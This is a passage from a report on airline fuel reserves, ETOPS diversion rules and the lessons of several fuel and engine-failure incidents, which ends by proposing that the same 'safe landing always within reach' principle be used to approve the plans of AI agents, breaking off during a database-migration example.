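Suppose the five-hour flight is going to an isolated island and the nearest other airport is the one it left. The aircraft takes off with 28,000 kg of trip fuel, 1,400 kg of contingency fuel and 11,200 kg for the two hours, a total of 40,600 kg. If the crew set aside the contingency fuel and the 2,400 kg final reserve, the rest lasts about 6 hours 34 minutes at cruise, so in still air they can fly out for 3 hours 17 minutes and get back.

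At that point the island is 1 hour 43 minutes ahead. The crew commit to it using much more recent weather information than the planners had before departure. On arrival they can hold for about 1 hour 50 minutes before using the final reserve. That is long enough for most thunderstorms to pass, but may not be long enough for fog to lift or a blocked runway to be cleared. The procedure makes the crew much less likely to commit to an airport that then closes, but it does not give them a second place to land.

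### American exemptions from the forecast rules

A forecast often gives the expected weather, then worse weather that may occur for part of the time. The FAA counts these conditional phrases when it applies the domestic rules, so a possible half hour of fog can stop an airline from dispatching a flight.

Exemption 3585 has let the airlines that hold it dispatch such flights if they add a second alternate. The main forecast for the destination must still be good enough, and the conditional visibility must be at least half the normal minimum. Conditional weather at the first alternate may also be as low as half its minimums, but the forecast for the second alternate must meet its minimums throughout. If the destination and first alternate each had an independent 30 percent chance of closing, the chance of losing both would be 9 percent. If the same fog affected both, that chance could be close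 to 30 percent, which is why the exemption requires a better forecast for the second alternate.

Other exemptions have let airlines omit the alternate when the forecast ceiling is 1,000 feet instead of 2,000, if the aircraft is equipped and the crew qualified for suitable approaches. The FAA has made these changes airline by airline, without amending the underlying regulations. It last amended the domestic fuel rule in 1995 and the international one in 1996.

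### Contingency fuel from an airline's own record

Europe's 5 percent is a round number. EASA concedes that its fixed contingency amounts "have no science behind them". Airlines with approval can choose other methods, though none may give less than five minutes of holding fuel:

- 3 percent of trip fuel, if the plan includes a suitably placed airport along the way
- enough for 20 minutes at the planned trip consumption
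- an amount based on the airline's own statistics for that route and aircraft type

Twenty minutes is less than 5 percent of any flight longer than 6 hours 40 minutes. All three methods require the airline to monitor each aircraft's fuel consumption, because a worn engine or a dented wing can make one aircraft burn more than another of the same type.

For the statistical method, the airline collects two years of data. It subtracts the planned trip fuel from the fuel each flight burned, corrects for differences in take-off weight and aircraft performance, and expresses the result as a percentage. It may group the flights by season or arrival time and give recent ones more weight. It then chooses a coverage, which is the share of flights that the contingency fuel should be enough for, commonly 90, 95 or 99 percent.

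Suppose flights on a ten-hour route burn 0.5 percent more than planned on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the differences follow a normal distribution, as EASA's method assumes, these are the amounts the airline would need:

| Coverage | Contingency fuel | Flights that need more |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1,360 kg | 1 in 10 |
| 95 percent | 1,660 kg | 1 in 20 |
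| 99 percent | 2,230 kg | 1 in 100 |
| Fixed 5 percent rule | 2,800 kg | 1 in 740 |

Moving from the fixed rule to 95 percent coverage saves 1,140 kg on every flight. On a daily service, about 18 flights a year would then use up their contingency fuel, compared with one every two years under the fixed rule. These flights still have their alternate fuel and final reserve, so most will land normally. But flights will dip into the next reserve far more often, so it matters more that this reserve is sound.

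The method's main advantage is that it sets the spare fuel for each route from past consumption on that route. EASA compares two routes on which 95 percent coverage requires 2,593 kg and 1,334 kg respectively, because consumption is much less predictable on the first. A fixed percentage could give the first route too little fuel and the second too much.

Setting contingency fuel from past flights is least reliable for rare, bad flights, because the records contain so few of them. A daily service makes 730 flights in two years, and only about seven of them fall beyond the 99th percentile for fuel use. A weekly service has about one. Fitting a normal curve allows the extremes to be estimated from typical flights, but fuel consumption is probably lopsided, because a storm can add an hour of holding and nothing can save that much time. Bad flights also happen together. When a storm closes a hub,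 dozens of aircraft may use up their contingency fuel at the same time and divert to the same few alternates.

EASA reminds pilots that the statistics include routine delays but not the weather on the day. It considers forecast fog or strong winds a good reason for the captain to add discretionary fuel.

Airlines can also reduce contingency fuel by choosing a decision point on the route and a refuelling airport within reach of it. They then carry the 5 percent only for the stretch from the decision point to the destination. A ten-hour flight with two hours left after that point would need 560 kg instead of 2,800 kg. The aircraft must also have enough fuel to reach the refuelling airport, including the usual contingency fuel for that flight. If it has burned too much by the decision point, it lands at the refuelling airport. The airline therefore mainly risks money and delay, whereas a bad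 estimate under the statistical method leaves the aircraft with less fuel at its destination. US airlines can do something similar by dispatching a flight to a nearer airport and redispatching it to its real destination on the way.

### Europe's three schemes

The 2021 regulation sorts these options into three kinds of fuel scheme. Each scheme must cover fuel planning, the choice of airports and fuel management in flight, and the national authority must approve it. In its comment in EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-06 (A)* (2020), Lufthansa supported combining the three subjects and said its internal investigations had traced fuel incidents to a combination of poor planning, poor fuel management and late decisions to divert.

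| Scheme | What it allows | What the airline must have |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The standard reserves, including 5 percent contingency fuel | Consumption data from the manufacturer or its own aircraft, and regular fuel checks |
| Basic with variations | Published exceptions, such as statistical contingency fuel or no alternate | The safeguards listed for each exception, but no risk assessment of its own |
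| Individual | Reserves or airport rules designed by the airline | At least two years of data, safety indicators, close contact with crews in flight, and a risk assessment showing equivalent safety |

The safeguards required for variations differ widely. An airline that wants to fly without an alternate needs good weather and two runways but no special monitoring. An airline that wants to use lower weather margins at alternates needs a computerised planning system and staff who follow each flight and send the crew new safety information. American dispatchers already have to send crews such information on scheduled flights.

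One such variation would let an airline use Munich, where both runways have Category III landing systems, as an alternate with a forecast of only 100 feet and 375 metres. If the aircraft needs 200 feet and 550 metres to land with an engine out, the airline must use those figures instead. EASA does not allow these lower margins for isolated airports or ETOPS alternates.

Individual schemes can reduce the fuel requirement much further. In one of EASA's examples, an airline returning to its own base plans to divert from the holding point rather than after a failed approach. A large aircraft then arrives at the holding point with 11 tonnes of fuel instead of 13. Its crew must choose between the two airports before starting the approach, whereas under the basic scheme they could abandon a landing and still reach the alternate. To compensate, the airline's control centre must be in direct contact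 with the airport's controllers. The saving is up to 900 kg for an Airbus A320 and 1,800 kg for a Boeing 777.

Another example removes the six-hour limit on flights without an alternate and allows a forecast ceiling of 1,000 feet and visibility of 2,000 metres. It still requires two runways and 15 minutes of holding fuel. The forecast must extend six hours past arrival and show no thunderstorms. An airline needs its own evidence and approval before it can adopt these examples.

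EASA's flight standards director, Jesper Rasmussen, argued that there was no reason to carry more reserve fuel than necessary, because the extra weight makes aircraft burn more fuel, and that better data made it safe to carry less. Travel Radar estimated that this could save up to about a million tonnes of fuel a year, or 1 percent of emissions from European flights.

### Can an airline show that less fuel is as safe?

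Before applying for an individual scheme, an airline must measure how safe its current scheme is. EASA suggests counting diversions, minimum fuel calls, landings below the final reserve, and flights that used more than their contingency and discretionary fuel.

The most serious of these events are the hardest to use because they are so rare. Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights in two years, and one flight in 100,000 lands with less than its final reserve fuel, so the airline would expect one such landing. If a new scheme doubled the risk, it would expect two, but there would still be a 14 percent chance of none. If the scheme did not change the risk, there would be a 26 percent chance of two or more. The authority therefore has to rely largely on more common events, and pilots often misuse one of these, the minimum fuel call.

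During EASA's consultation, Gabriel Arroyo asked for a minimum number of flights on each route, because the route that most needs the fuel may be the one the airline flies least. Sweden's transport agency also wanted guidance on a minimum. Lufthansa thought no single number would suit every airline, and EASA agreed, leaving the figure to each airline and its authority. This is reasonable because airlines vary so much in size, but the outcome then depends on how well the authority understands statistics.

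Arroyo also pointed to errors that a reserve based on normal variation might not cover, such as entering the wrong aircraft weight or using an average wind instead of the actual one. He wanted authorities to approve each scheme for a particular planning tool. EASA did not adopt this proposal but added training for dispatchers when the software changes.

### The pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots' unions, supported the idea of flexible schemes but raised three concerns. It wanted the captain to keep final authority over the fuel for each flight. It asked for a basic minimum in every individual scheme to cover events not foreseen in the risk assessment. It also warned that fuel incidents could increase if a national authority misjudged an airline's ability to run such a scheme.

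EASA noted the first point, and the regulation lets the captain add discretionary fuel. It replied to the second that an authority could withdraw the scheme if the airline missed its agreed safety targets. That protects less than a minimum would, because it takes effect only after results have worsened. The regulation does require airlines to plan every jet flight with at least 30 minutes of final reserve fuel, plus another 15 minutes if the flight has no alternate. But it sets no figure for contingency fuel, so an individual scheme could reduce that fuel too much.

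EASA accepted the third concern and promised to issue guidance and check how national authorities applied the rules. Before approving an individual scheme, an authority must confirm the airline's baseline record, its management and its risk assessment. It must then reassess the scheme periodically and decide whether to amend or revoke it. EASA declined a further request to make strict oversight a stated aim of the new rules because it believed the rules were already robust. The association still had concerns when the rules took effect in October 2022, and it listed them in a leaflet for pilots. SNPL's *Briefing Leaflet ECA* (2022) announced the leaflet.

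The quality of oversight matters more as more authorities start to approve fuel schemes. North Macedonia's CAA gives its inspectors a form for every kind of scheme, including those an airline designs entirely for itself (*Fuel Scheme Approval (A) Checklist*, 2026).

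## Has the fallback worked, and what has defeated it?

On 17 March 2003, United Airlines Flight 842 was crossing the Pacific from Auckland to Los Angeles when the oil pressure in one engine dropped. The crew shut the engine down and diverted the Boeing 777, with 255 passengers aboard, to Kona, Hawaii. According to Aviation Week's *Record Diversion*, the plane flew for 192 minutes on one engine against strong headwinds.

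Some accounts give 177 minutes instead. A pilots' forum post, *The Longest ETOPS S.E. Diversion (thus far)*, attributes a figure of just over three hours to United and 190 to 193 minutes to the FAA, so the higher number is probably right. A 180-minute limit assumes still air, so the higher number does not mean the flight broke one. At an airspeed of 420 knots, a flight that takes 192 minutes against a 50-knot headwind would take 169 minutes in still air.

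The diversion was a good test of the fuel plan, the choice of airport and everything the surviving engine had to support. It showed little about the engine's reliability, because even a 1952 piston engine, which failed about once in 4,000 hours, would have kept running for 192 minutes more than 99.9 percent of the time.

### The record since 1985

Supporters of ETOPS often say that no ETOPS flight has been lost to a danger the rules address. The claim appears to be true, but it depends on which dangers count. Air France Flight 447, a twin-engine A330, crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the crew stalled the aircraft. Both engines were running, and the aircraft hit the water less than five minutes after the trouble began. It is fair to exclude this accident because a closer airport would not have helped.

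Airlines were making more than 1,000 ETOPS flights a day by 2004. At that rate, they would have made about 8 million more by the end of 2026, so 10 million since 1985 is a cautious round estimate. Engines also improved over the period. Heinzerling and China's regulator reported shutdown rates between 0.002 and 0.005 per 1,000 engine-hours, a quarter or less of the FAA's limit of 0.02 for 180-minute ETOPS.

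Even with no recorded losses, the risk per flight could be surprisingly high. If each flight has a probability p of ending in such a loss, the chance of no losses in n flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. For 10 million flights without a loss, the limit is about 3 in 10 million.

If the flights averaged eight hours, the upper limit is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is roughly an eighth of the 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ that EASA allows for fatal accidents from all causes, so it is evidence that long diversions have not made twins unusually dangerous. But it is nearly 40 times EASA's target of 10⁻⁹ for two independent engine failures. Confirming that target would take 3 billion flight hours without a double failure, or about a thousand years at 1,000 eight-hour flights a day.

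Even these figures make the record look better than it is, because most of a flight's hours are close to an airport. If only two hours of an eight-hour flight belong to the ETOPS portion, 10 million flights provide 20 million relevant hours, and the upper limit rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The count of losses also does not distinguish narrow escapes from uneventful flights. Several airliners have lost power in every engine and landed with everyone alive, and the investigations of those flights are more informative about how the fallback can fail than millions of uneventful flights are.

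### Eastern 855: one mistake on three engines

Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 left Miami for Nassau on 5 May 1983 with 172 people aboard. The aircraft was a Lockheed L-1011, which had three engines, while regulators were then worried about twin-engine aircraft. During the descent, the crew saw low oil pressure in the No. 2 engine and shut it down. Nassau was about 50 miles away, but the weather there was getting worse, and the captain turned back to Miami.

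Then the oil gauges for all three engines fell to zero. The crew told controllers that the readings were probably false, since the chance of losing all the oil in three engines was "almost nil." The captain later estimated the chance at one in millions. The No. 3 engine stopped about five minutes after that call, and No. 1 stopped five minutes later. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 while the cabin crew prepared the passengers for a landing in the sea. The pilots restarted No. 2 on the third attempt and landed in Miami on that engine alone.

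The three engines shared a fault, so the crew's arithmetic, which would have been reasonable for separate failures, did not apply. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Eastern Air Lines, Inc., Lockheed L-1011, N334EA, Miami International Airport, Miami, Florida* (1984) states that mechanics had worked on all three engines overnight, replacing the magnetic plug that collects metal particles from the oil. Each new plug needed two rubber sealing rings (O-rings), but none had any. All three engines leaked oil from the moment they started.

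The mechanics normally took the plugs from a cabinet in the foreman's office, with the O-rings already fitted. That night the cabinet was empty. One mechanic went to the stock room for the first time and came back with three plugs in sealed plastic, each tagged as serviceable. He assumed they were complete, fitted two by feel and gave the third to a colleague, who made the same assumption. They turned each engine over with its starter for about ten seconds to check for leaks and saw none.

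Eastern estimated that it had changed more than 100,000 of these plugs since October 1981. The NTSB counted three engine shutdowns in that period caused by plugs without O-rings. If such omissions happened independently in 3 of every 100,000 changes, all three engines on an L-1011 would be affected about once in 37 trillion sets of changes, but this happened after roughly 33,000 sets. The calculation assumed independence, so it left out the empty cabinet, a single cause that affected all three engines.

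The maintenance check was a safety measure. After several engine failures, Rolls-Royce had recommended inspecting the plugs about every 25 flight hours instead of every 250. Eastern went from inspecting them roughly every 90 hours to every 22, so its mechanics had about four times as many chances both to find a worn engine and to leave off the seals.

Eastern had plenty of warning. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984) lists 12 earlier incidents of oil loss on these engines in 20 months, eight of which led to a shutdown. After the first four, the FAA had Eastern revise its instructions, and the airline issued a notice telling mechanics to fit new O-rings every time. Neither mechanic who worked on the Flight 855 aircraft had read it. The FAA's inspector for the airline knew about all 12 incidents but blamed each one on the individual mechanic, who was usually disciplined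 or retrained.

The incidents were also easy to miss among the airline's other engine troubles. Eastern's monthly figures show about 200 shutdowns of these engines from September 1981 to April 1983, many because crews had orders to shut down an engine at the first sign of vibration. The three caused by missing O-rings were less than 2 percent of the total, so the fleet's shutdown rate would have been almost the same without them, even though missing O-rings were the fault that could stop every engine at once.

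Within two weeks, Eastern began supplying the O-rings in a separate package, so that a mechanic had to handle them, and required each engine to be turned for at least 30 seconds to check for leaks. The NTSB asked the FAA to give its inspectors analyses of trends across incidents and to have the inspectors report whether the fixes they ordered had worked.

The crew saved the aircraft by shutting down one engine as a precaution at the first warning, before a lack of oil could destroy the engine. It later restarted, although it had less oil left than the two that failed. If the crew had distrusted the first warning as they did the later ones, they might have had no engine to restart.

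### How much does separating the mechanics help?

The ETOPS limit on dual maintenance addresses this kind of failure. Under section 121.374 of the US regulations, an airline may not work on the same important system on both engines during one maintenance visit if a mistake could disable that system. The rule covers other duplicated systems too. If the airline cannot avoid doing both in one visit, it must use a different technician for each, or have a second qualified person directly supervise the one who does both. The airline must then test the work on the ground, and in flight if its programme requires it.

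Flight 855 shows why servicing a twin's engines on different nights is much safer than assigning them to different mechanics. Two mechanics shared the job, and the second repeated the first one's mistake because he had the same parts, habits and misleading tag. If each had fitted one plug on a twin, both engines would still have lacked seals. If the work had been done on different nights, the airline would probably have discovered the first engine's leak before anyone touched the other.

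Suppose a technician makes a dangerous mistake on the first engine in one job out of 10,000, and repeats it on the second engine half the time. Both engines are then faulty after 1 in 20,000 visits. If a different technician worked on each engine and their mistakes were independent, both engines would be faulty after 1 in 100 million visits. But if one mistake in ten comes from something the technicians share, such as a wrong part or an ambiguous manual, the figure is about 1 in 100,000. Using a second technician then reduces the risk fivefold instead of 5,000-fold. A test that catches nine out of ten of the remaining faults would reduce it another tenfold.

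These rates are invented, but they show why a good test can be more useful than a second mechanic. The test on Flight 855 missed the oil leaks because nobody had told the mechanics how long it had to last. They turned the engines with the starter for ten seconds, which was too short to show a leak, and the oil took more than half an hour of running to drain.

The dual-maintenance rule does not prevent faults that were already present when the aircraft was delivered or that come from its fuel. The FAA also exempted aircraft with three or four engines from the ETOPS maintenance programme, so even now the rule would not cover a three-engine L-1011.

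### Air Canada 143: every reserve wrong at once

Eleven weeks after the Eastern flight, an Air Canada 767 ran out of fuel at 41,000 feet between Ottawa and Edmonton. Richard Taylor cited this incident in Boeing's case for twins. The flight was over land and had nothing to do with ETOPS.

The aircraft's fuel gauges were not working, so ground staff in Montreal measured the fuel with sticks under the wings and found 7,682 litres. The flight needed 22,300 kg. To convert litres to kilograms, they multiplied by 1.77, which is the weight of a litre of jet fuel in pounds. The correct factor was about 0.8. The calculation went like this:

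| Step | With the wrong factor | With the right factor |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already in the tanks | 13,597 kg | 6,169 kg |
| Fuel still needed | 8,703 kg | 16,131 kg |
| Amount to add | 4,917 litres | 20,088 litres |

The aircraft left with about 10,100 kg of fuel, 45 percent of what the crew thought they had. The plan included fuel for the trip, contingencies, an alternate and holding, but the reserves offered no protection because pounds had been mistaken for kilograms across the entire fuel load.

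The captain had the tanks measured again during the stop in Ottawa. The staff there also used 1.77, so the second measurement agreed with the first and made everyone more confident. Repeating the measurement can catch a misread stick, but not a wrong number used in both calculations. Comparing the volume on the fuel truck's meter with a typical load for the route would have been a cruder check, but it might have worked better.

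The pilots glided to a former air force base at Gimli, Manitoba, where all 69 people aboard survived. The Canadian inquiry under Justice George Lockwood found that Air Canada had not clearly assigned anyone to calculate fuel when the gauges failed. The flight engineer had done this on older aircraft, but the 767 did not have one. The inquiry called for the airline to assign the task, train its staff properly in metric units and keep more spare parts for the gauges. It also criticised the airline for dispatching the aircraft with blank gauges, which the list of equipment required for flight did not permit.

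### Air Transat 236: the fallback leaked away

Air Transat Flight 236 came closer than any other known ETOPS flight to spoiling the safety record. On 24 August 2001, the A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people aboard when fuel began pouring from a cracked line on the right engine. Mechanics had replaced that engine a few days earlier. Portugal's accident investigators found that the mechanics had combined parts from two versions of the engine, which left a hydraulic line pressing against the fuel line until the fuel line cracked.

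The first clear sign in the cockpit was a warning that the two wings held unequal amounts of fuel. Pilots normally correct this by opening a valve that lets the fuller side feed both engines. The crew did so from memory, without consulting the printed checklist, which included a caution about leaks. The open valve sent fuel from the left wing to the leaking engine.

When the fuel quantity had fallen far below the planned amount, the crew diverted to Lajes in the Azores, still suspecting a computer fault. The right engine stopped about 150 nautical miles from the airport, and the left stopped 13 minutes later, about 65 nautical miles away. The captain glided the rest of the way in 19 minutes and had to make a full turn near the airport to lose height. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

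The plan had been sound in ETOPS terms. The aircraft had left Toronto with about 4.5 tonnes more fuel than the rules required, and it had an adequate airport within reach. But the critical fuel calculation covers engine failure and loss of cabin pressure, and both cases assume that fuel stays in the tanks until an engine burns it. A larger reserve would have given the crew more time to find the leak, but much of the extra fuel would also have leaked with the valve open.

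The margin was smaller than the successful glide suggests. If the fuel had run out ten minutes earlier, the aircraft would have been about 130 nautical miles from Lajes, and an A330 can glide perhaps 100 nautical miles from that height.

Air Transat 236 is the only known complete loss of power on an ETOPS flight. One such loss in 10 million eight-hour flights is a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than ten times EASA's target for independent failures. Because this estimate rests on a single event, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Still, the calculation for independent failures did not include the cause of that event.

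French and American regulators ordered changes to Airbus flight manuals so that crews would rule out a leak before opening the valve. Airbus added a warning for when fuel drops faster than the engines could be burning it. Since 2007, the FAA has required new ETOPS designs to have a low-fuel warning that allows for a possible leak and comes early enough for a safe diversion.

Procedures have not stopped pilots from overlooking fuel leaks. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's bulletin *Boeing 737-8200 MAX, EI-HEZ* (2026) describes how a Ryanair 737 flying from Venice to Manchester in April 2025 began leaking fuel and diverted to London Stansted. AeroInside's *Ryanair B38M near London on Apr 24th 2025, fuel leak* (2026) quotes the finding that the pilots balanced the fuel from memory without considering a leak, as the Air Transat crew had done. Once they knew about the leak, they chose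 not to finish the checklist, which would have had them shut down the engine. They landed without injuries because an airport was nearby, but the same delay could have been far more serious over the mid-Atlantic.

### British Airways 38: ice that no test had looked for

The previous cases involved mistakes by people, but on British Airways Flight 38 the fuel met the specification, the aircraft was properly maintained and the crew did nothing wrong. The 777 was arriving at London Heathrow from Beijing on 17 January 2008 when, at about 720 feet, its right engine stopped responding to the demand for more thrust. The left engine did the same seven seconds later. The aircraft came down on the grass short of the runway, and all 152 people aboard survived.

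If the two failures had been independent, the chance of the second happening within those seven seconds would have been about 1 in 26 million, even at the high failure rate that EASA assumes for a surviving engine. The AAIB traced both failures to ice. All jet fuel contains a little water, and during the long, cold flight some of that water had frozen onto the inside of the fuel pipes. When the engines needed more fuel on the approach, the ice broke loose and blocked the heat exchangers, which use hot engine oil to warm the fuel.

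Engineers had tested the system for ice, but they expected small particles in the fuel and had not considered that ice could build up and break loose all at once. The certification rules didn't require them to. This combination of 777 and engine had flown about 6.5 million hours without such an accident. That is 13 million engine-hours, 52 times the service record the FAA traditionally asked for before a first ETOPS approval. So the cause could have gone undetected through any test programme or waiting period that regulators have proposed.

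No diversion-time limit would have made a difference, since the aircraft was less than a minute from the runway. But the ice could have broken loose elsewhere. In November 2008, ice restricted the fuel flow to one engine of a Delta 777 cruising over Montana. The crew reduced the engine to idle, the ice melted, and the engine recovered. Regulators first required procedures to keep ice from building up and then ordered airlines to fit a redesigned heat exchanger.

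A twin with engines of two different designs might have lost only one engine, but airlines don't operate such aircraft, and mixing designs would create maintenance problems. The practical defence was to learn quickly from the first event. That worked here because the aircraft came down on an airfield with its wreckage and recordings intact. Investigators would have had much more trouble identifying ice as the cause if the aircraft had sunk in an ocean, because ice melts.

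### Mildura: fog at both airports

An alternate airport is supposed to give a flight a second chance to land that doesn't depend on the first. That independence failed on 18 June 2013 for two Boeing 737s bound for Adelaide. They were Velocity 1384, a Virgin Australia flight from Brisbane with 91 people aboard, and Qantas 735, from Sydney with 152. Both flights were planned on a forecast of good weather, so Australian rules did not require either to carry fuel for an alternate.

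The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed the morning in *Landing below minima due to fog involving Boeing 737s, VH-YIR and VH-VYK* (2016). At 7:00 forecasters gave Adelaide a 30 percent chance of fog. At 8:00 they predicted fog that would clear by 9:00, shortly before both aircraft were due. They kept pushing back the clearing time and did not issue a forecast without fog until 12:30.

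The Qantas crew tracked these changes and had enough fuel to wait about 45 minutes. Virgin's ground staff also saw them but did not pass them on to the pilots, partly because a forecaster had assured the company's meteorologist that the fog would lift. Air traffic control told the Virgin crew about the fog at 8:44, when they were nearly there.

Both crews considered landing at Adelaide on autopilot, which their aircraft could do in fog. They diverted to Mildura, about half an hour away, because reports from there gave visibility above 10 km and cloud no lower than 3,400 feet. This was sensible given what they knew, but Mildura had no precision approach, and pilots needed to see the runway from around 400 to 500 feet above the ground.

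Between 9:25 and 9:31, visibility at Mildura fell from about 28 km to 1 km. An air ambulance pilot had reported low cloud at 9:16, but neither airliner was yet on that radio frequency. The airport's automatic weather broadcast was out of order. A controller read out the new conditions at 9:36, while both crews were talking on another frequency.

Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 190911* reproduces the finding that by then neither aircraft had enough fuel to reach any other airport. Qantas 735 landed first, descending below the permitted minimum and finding the runway under cloud at about 150 feet. Velocity 1384 had let it go ahead because the Virgin crew mistakenly believed the Qantas aircraft had less fuel, according to AVweb's *ATSB: 737 Lands With 1,179 Lbs. Fuel Remaining*. The Virgin crew descended to 132 feet on their first approach without seeing the runway ahead,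 and climbed away. They landed on the second attempt, with the passengers braced for a crash, and stopped with 535 kg of fuel left, enough for about 15 minutes.

The plan's failure did not depend on the two fogs having the same cause. The flights were not required to carry fuel for an alternate, so after waiting or descending at Adelaide, the crews could reach only one other airport. The decision to divert there relied on a report of current weather, although the landing was still half an hour away.

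Airport forecasts also omit some of the risk. ICAO does not allow them to mention fog if its probability is below 30 percent, so a flight planner cannot tell a 25 percent chance from none. Australia has a briefing for these smaller probabilities, called a code grey, and forecasters had issued one for possible fog at Adelaide. But the next regular forecast would normally have cancelled it, and airlines mostly used these briefings for long flights.

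The response concentrated on getting information to pilots. Australia's air traffic service changed its manual so that controllers pass on the weather when an airport's broadcast is out of order, and the ATSB recommended a broader system for alerting crews to sudden changes. The Bureau of Meteorology improved its equipment. Virgin reorganised the team that follows its flights and strengthened its planning policies. These changes would have helped the Virgin crew more than the Qantas crew, who knew about the fog at Adelaide almost from the start and still landed below the minimum.

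### Manchester: a good alternate that refused the flight

The crew of Ryanair Flight 3418 took more precautions than the rules required. On 3 October 2025 they were flying from Pisa to Prestwick, near Glasgow, with 177 people aboard as Storm Amy crossed Scotland. The captain had loaded an extra 1,322 kg of fuel. *Wie einer Boeing 737-800 fast der Treibstoff ausging* (2026), a report by the German site aero.de, says this added 72 minutes of flying. The aircraft's final reserve was about 1,100 kg for 30 minutes, and at that rate the extra fuel would last closer to 36 minutes.

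They had also avoided the mistake of relying on an alternate in the same bad weather. They preferred Manchester to Glasgow because its forecast was better. The AAIB published its findings in September 2026, and Haynes (2026), in *Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel after three go-arounds*, describes how the plan came apart:

1. At Prestwick, a sudden change in the wind (windshear) set off a warning at 264 feet, and the captain climbed away.
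2. The crew waited until another 737 had landed, then tried again. A second warning sounded at about 50 feet.
3. They asked to divert to Manchester, as they had planned, and Manchester refused.
4. Glasgow was also reporting windshear, so they went to Edinburgh. A third warning forced them to abandon that approach at 745 feet, and they climbed away with 2,164 kg of fuel.
5. They declared a fuel emergency and flew to Manchester after all. The flight computer predicted that they would land with 300 kg.

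The aircraft landed with 363 kg of fuel, a third of its final reserve. This would have lasted about ten minutes in a holding pattern but only three at the power needed to abandon a landing. The AAIB thought it unlikely that the crew could have attempted another landing.

Manchester should have accepted the first request. Under its procedures, the airport's own control staff made the decision and were to accept diversions whenever there was room. Instead, they told air traffic control that a handling agent, one of the companies that service aircraft on the ground, could not take the flight. Investigators could not establish how that happened. The airport had already accepted 19 diversions that day.

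The crew's later decisions are easier to question. If they diverted from Edinburgh to Manchester, they would almost certainly land with less than their final reserve fuel, though in better weather. Another approach at Edinburgh could have let them land with the reserve intact, but if it failed, they might not have had enough fuel left to divert. The captain's preference for Manchester was defensible, but the AAIB noted that the crew never considered closer airports such as Newcastle on the way south, perhaps because they had thought of Manchester as their alternate from the start.

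Fuel planning assumes that a named alternate with good weather will take the aircraft. Airlines must check the forecast, the runway and the fuel needed to get there, but they do not have to reserve a place. A mayday call gives a crew priority, but European rules require one only once the crew expects to land with less than the final reserve. Until then, a busy airport can turn the aircraft away, and when a storm closes several airports, the others are likely to be busy.

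A similar case had already occurred in Britain in 2023. A Boeing 787 from Cancún was waiting to land at Manchester in high winds when its named alternate, East Midlands, refused it for lack of capacity. AAIB's *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025) reports that the aircraft diverted to Birmingham, met windshear there and landed on the second approach after declaring a fuel emergency. It had 1,250 kg of fuel left, more than 650 kg below its final reserve, according to *B788, en-route, northern UK, 2023*. East Midlands and Birmingham both changed how they handle diversions. After the Ryanair flight, Manchester reminded its staff and the companies working there that handling agents do not decide whether to accept a diversion.

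## What could these rules suggest for approving the plans of AI systems?

ETOPS and the fuel rules cover very different emergencies, but both allow an airline to fly a plan only if a safe landing remains within reach from every point along the route. The same condition could apply to an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by running commands, writing code or sending messages. Stopping partway through such a task can be dangerous if the agent has taken the old arrangement apart but has not finished the new one.

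After the 787's battery failures, DeSantis argued that regulators should apply ETOPS-like principles to novel aircraft technology. The further extension to AI is original to this report, as are the database example below and all its figures. The evidence about AI models comes from developers, testers and commentators who were not writing about aviation.

### A safe state within reach

Control engineers have a mathematical version of this condition. In model predictive control, which is common in chemical plants, a computer plans the next N steps, carries out the first, and then plans again using fresh measurements. A plan that works for N steps could still leave the plant heading for trouble at the next one. Engineers can prevent this by making every plan end in a terminal safe set, a group of states in which the system can stay indefinitely. A valid plan meets four conditions:

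- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), where x is the state, u is the action and f is a model of how the system responds.
- Every state and action stays within its permitted limits.
- The final state, x(N), is in the safe set S.
- From any state in S, some permitted action keeps the system in S.

Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, explain why the last condition is useful. If the computer has a valid plan now, it can make the next valid plan by dropping the step it has just taken and adding one that stays in S. It will therefore always have a valid plan, as long as f is accurate and nothing unexpected happens.

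An airliner parked at an airport is in such a safe set, but one in flight never is, because its fuel will run out. The basic method requires only that the planned course end safely, whereas ETOPS also requires somewhere to divert if something fails on the way. The predictive safety filter described by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) comes closer to this. A learning system proposes an action, and the filter allows it only if a backup path to the safe set would still exist afterwards. Otherwise the filter changes the action as little as possible.

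You can write the ETOPS rule in a similar way. For every point x on the plan, and every failure d on a list of failures:

- time to safety from x after d ≤ the approved limit
- resources needed from x after d ≤ resources left at x

These conditions are only as good as the list. Air Transat 236 met them, but the list did not include a fuel leak.

There is also seldom a reliable model for predicting the effects of an AI agent's actions. Engineers can use physics to predict roughly how a reactor will respond when they open or close a valve, but nobody has an equation for how a company's software will respond to a changed database table, so rehearsals would have to replace much of the calculation.

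### Separating planning from execution

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler proposed dividing work among AI systems instead of giving a goal to one system that plans and acts by itself. Some models would generate competing plans, and others would criticise and compare them. People would then choose a plan, and other systems would carry out its parts as limited tasks.

Airlines already work somewhat like this. The dispatcher and captain agree on a plan under the regulator's conditions, the crew fly it, and the dispatcher keeps checking it. The main benefit is that someone can examine a written plan before anything irreversible happens. But the separation adds little if the evaluators make the same mistakes as the planner, as the second mechanic on Eastern 855 repeated the first one's.

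ETOPS rules require separate approvals for the aircraft and the airline. Similarly, one AI approval could cover a particular version of a model with its tools and permissions, and a second could cover the company that uses it.

### Migrating a company's database

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to move its orders to a new database. The agent copies the data while the old database keeps working, switches the website to the new one, then deletes the old one. A separate log records each order before either database processes it.

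In the safe state, the old database serves customers and holds every order accepted so far, and the agent is disconnected. The company could stay in that state for months. Just stopping the agent would not be enough, because halfway through the switch orders might be split between the two databases.

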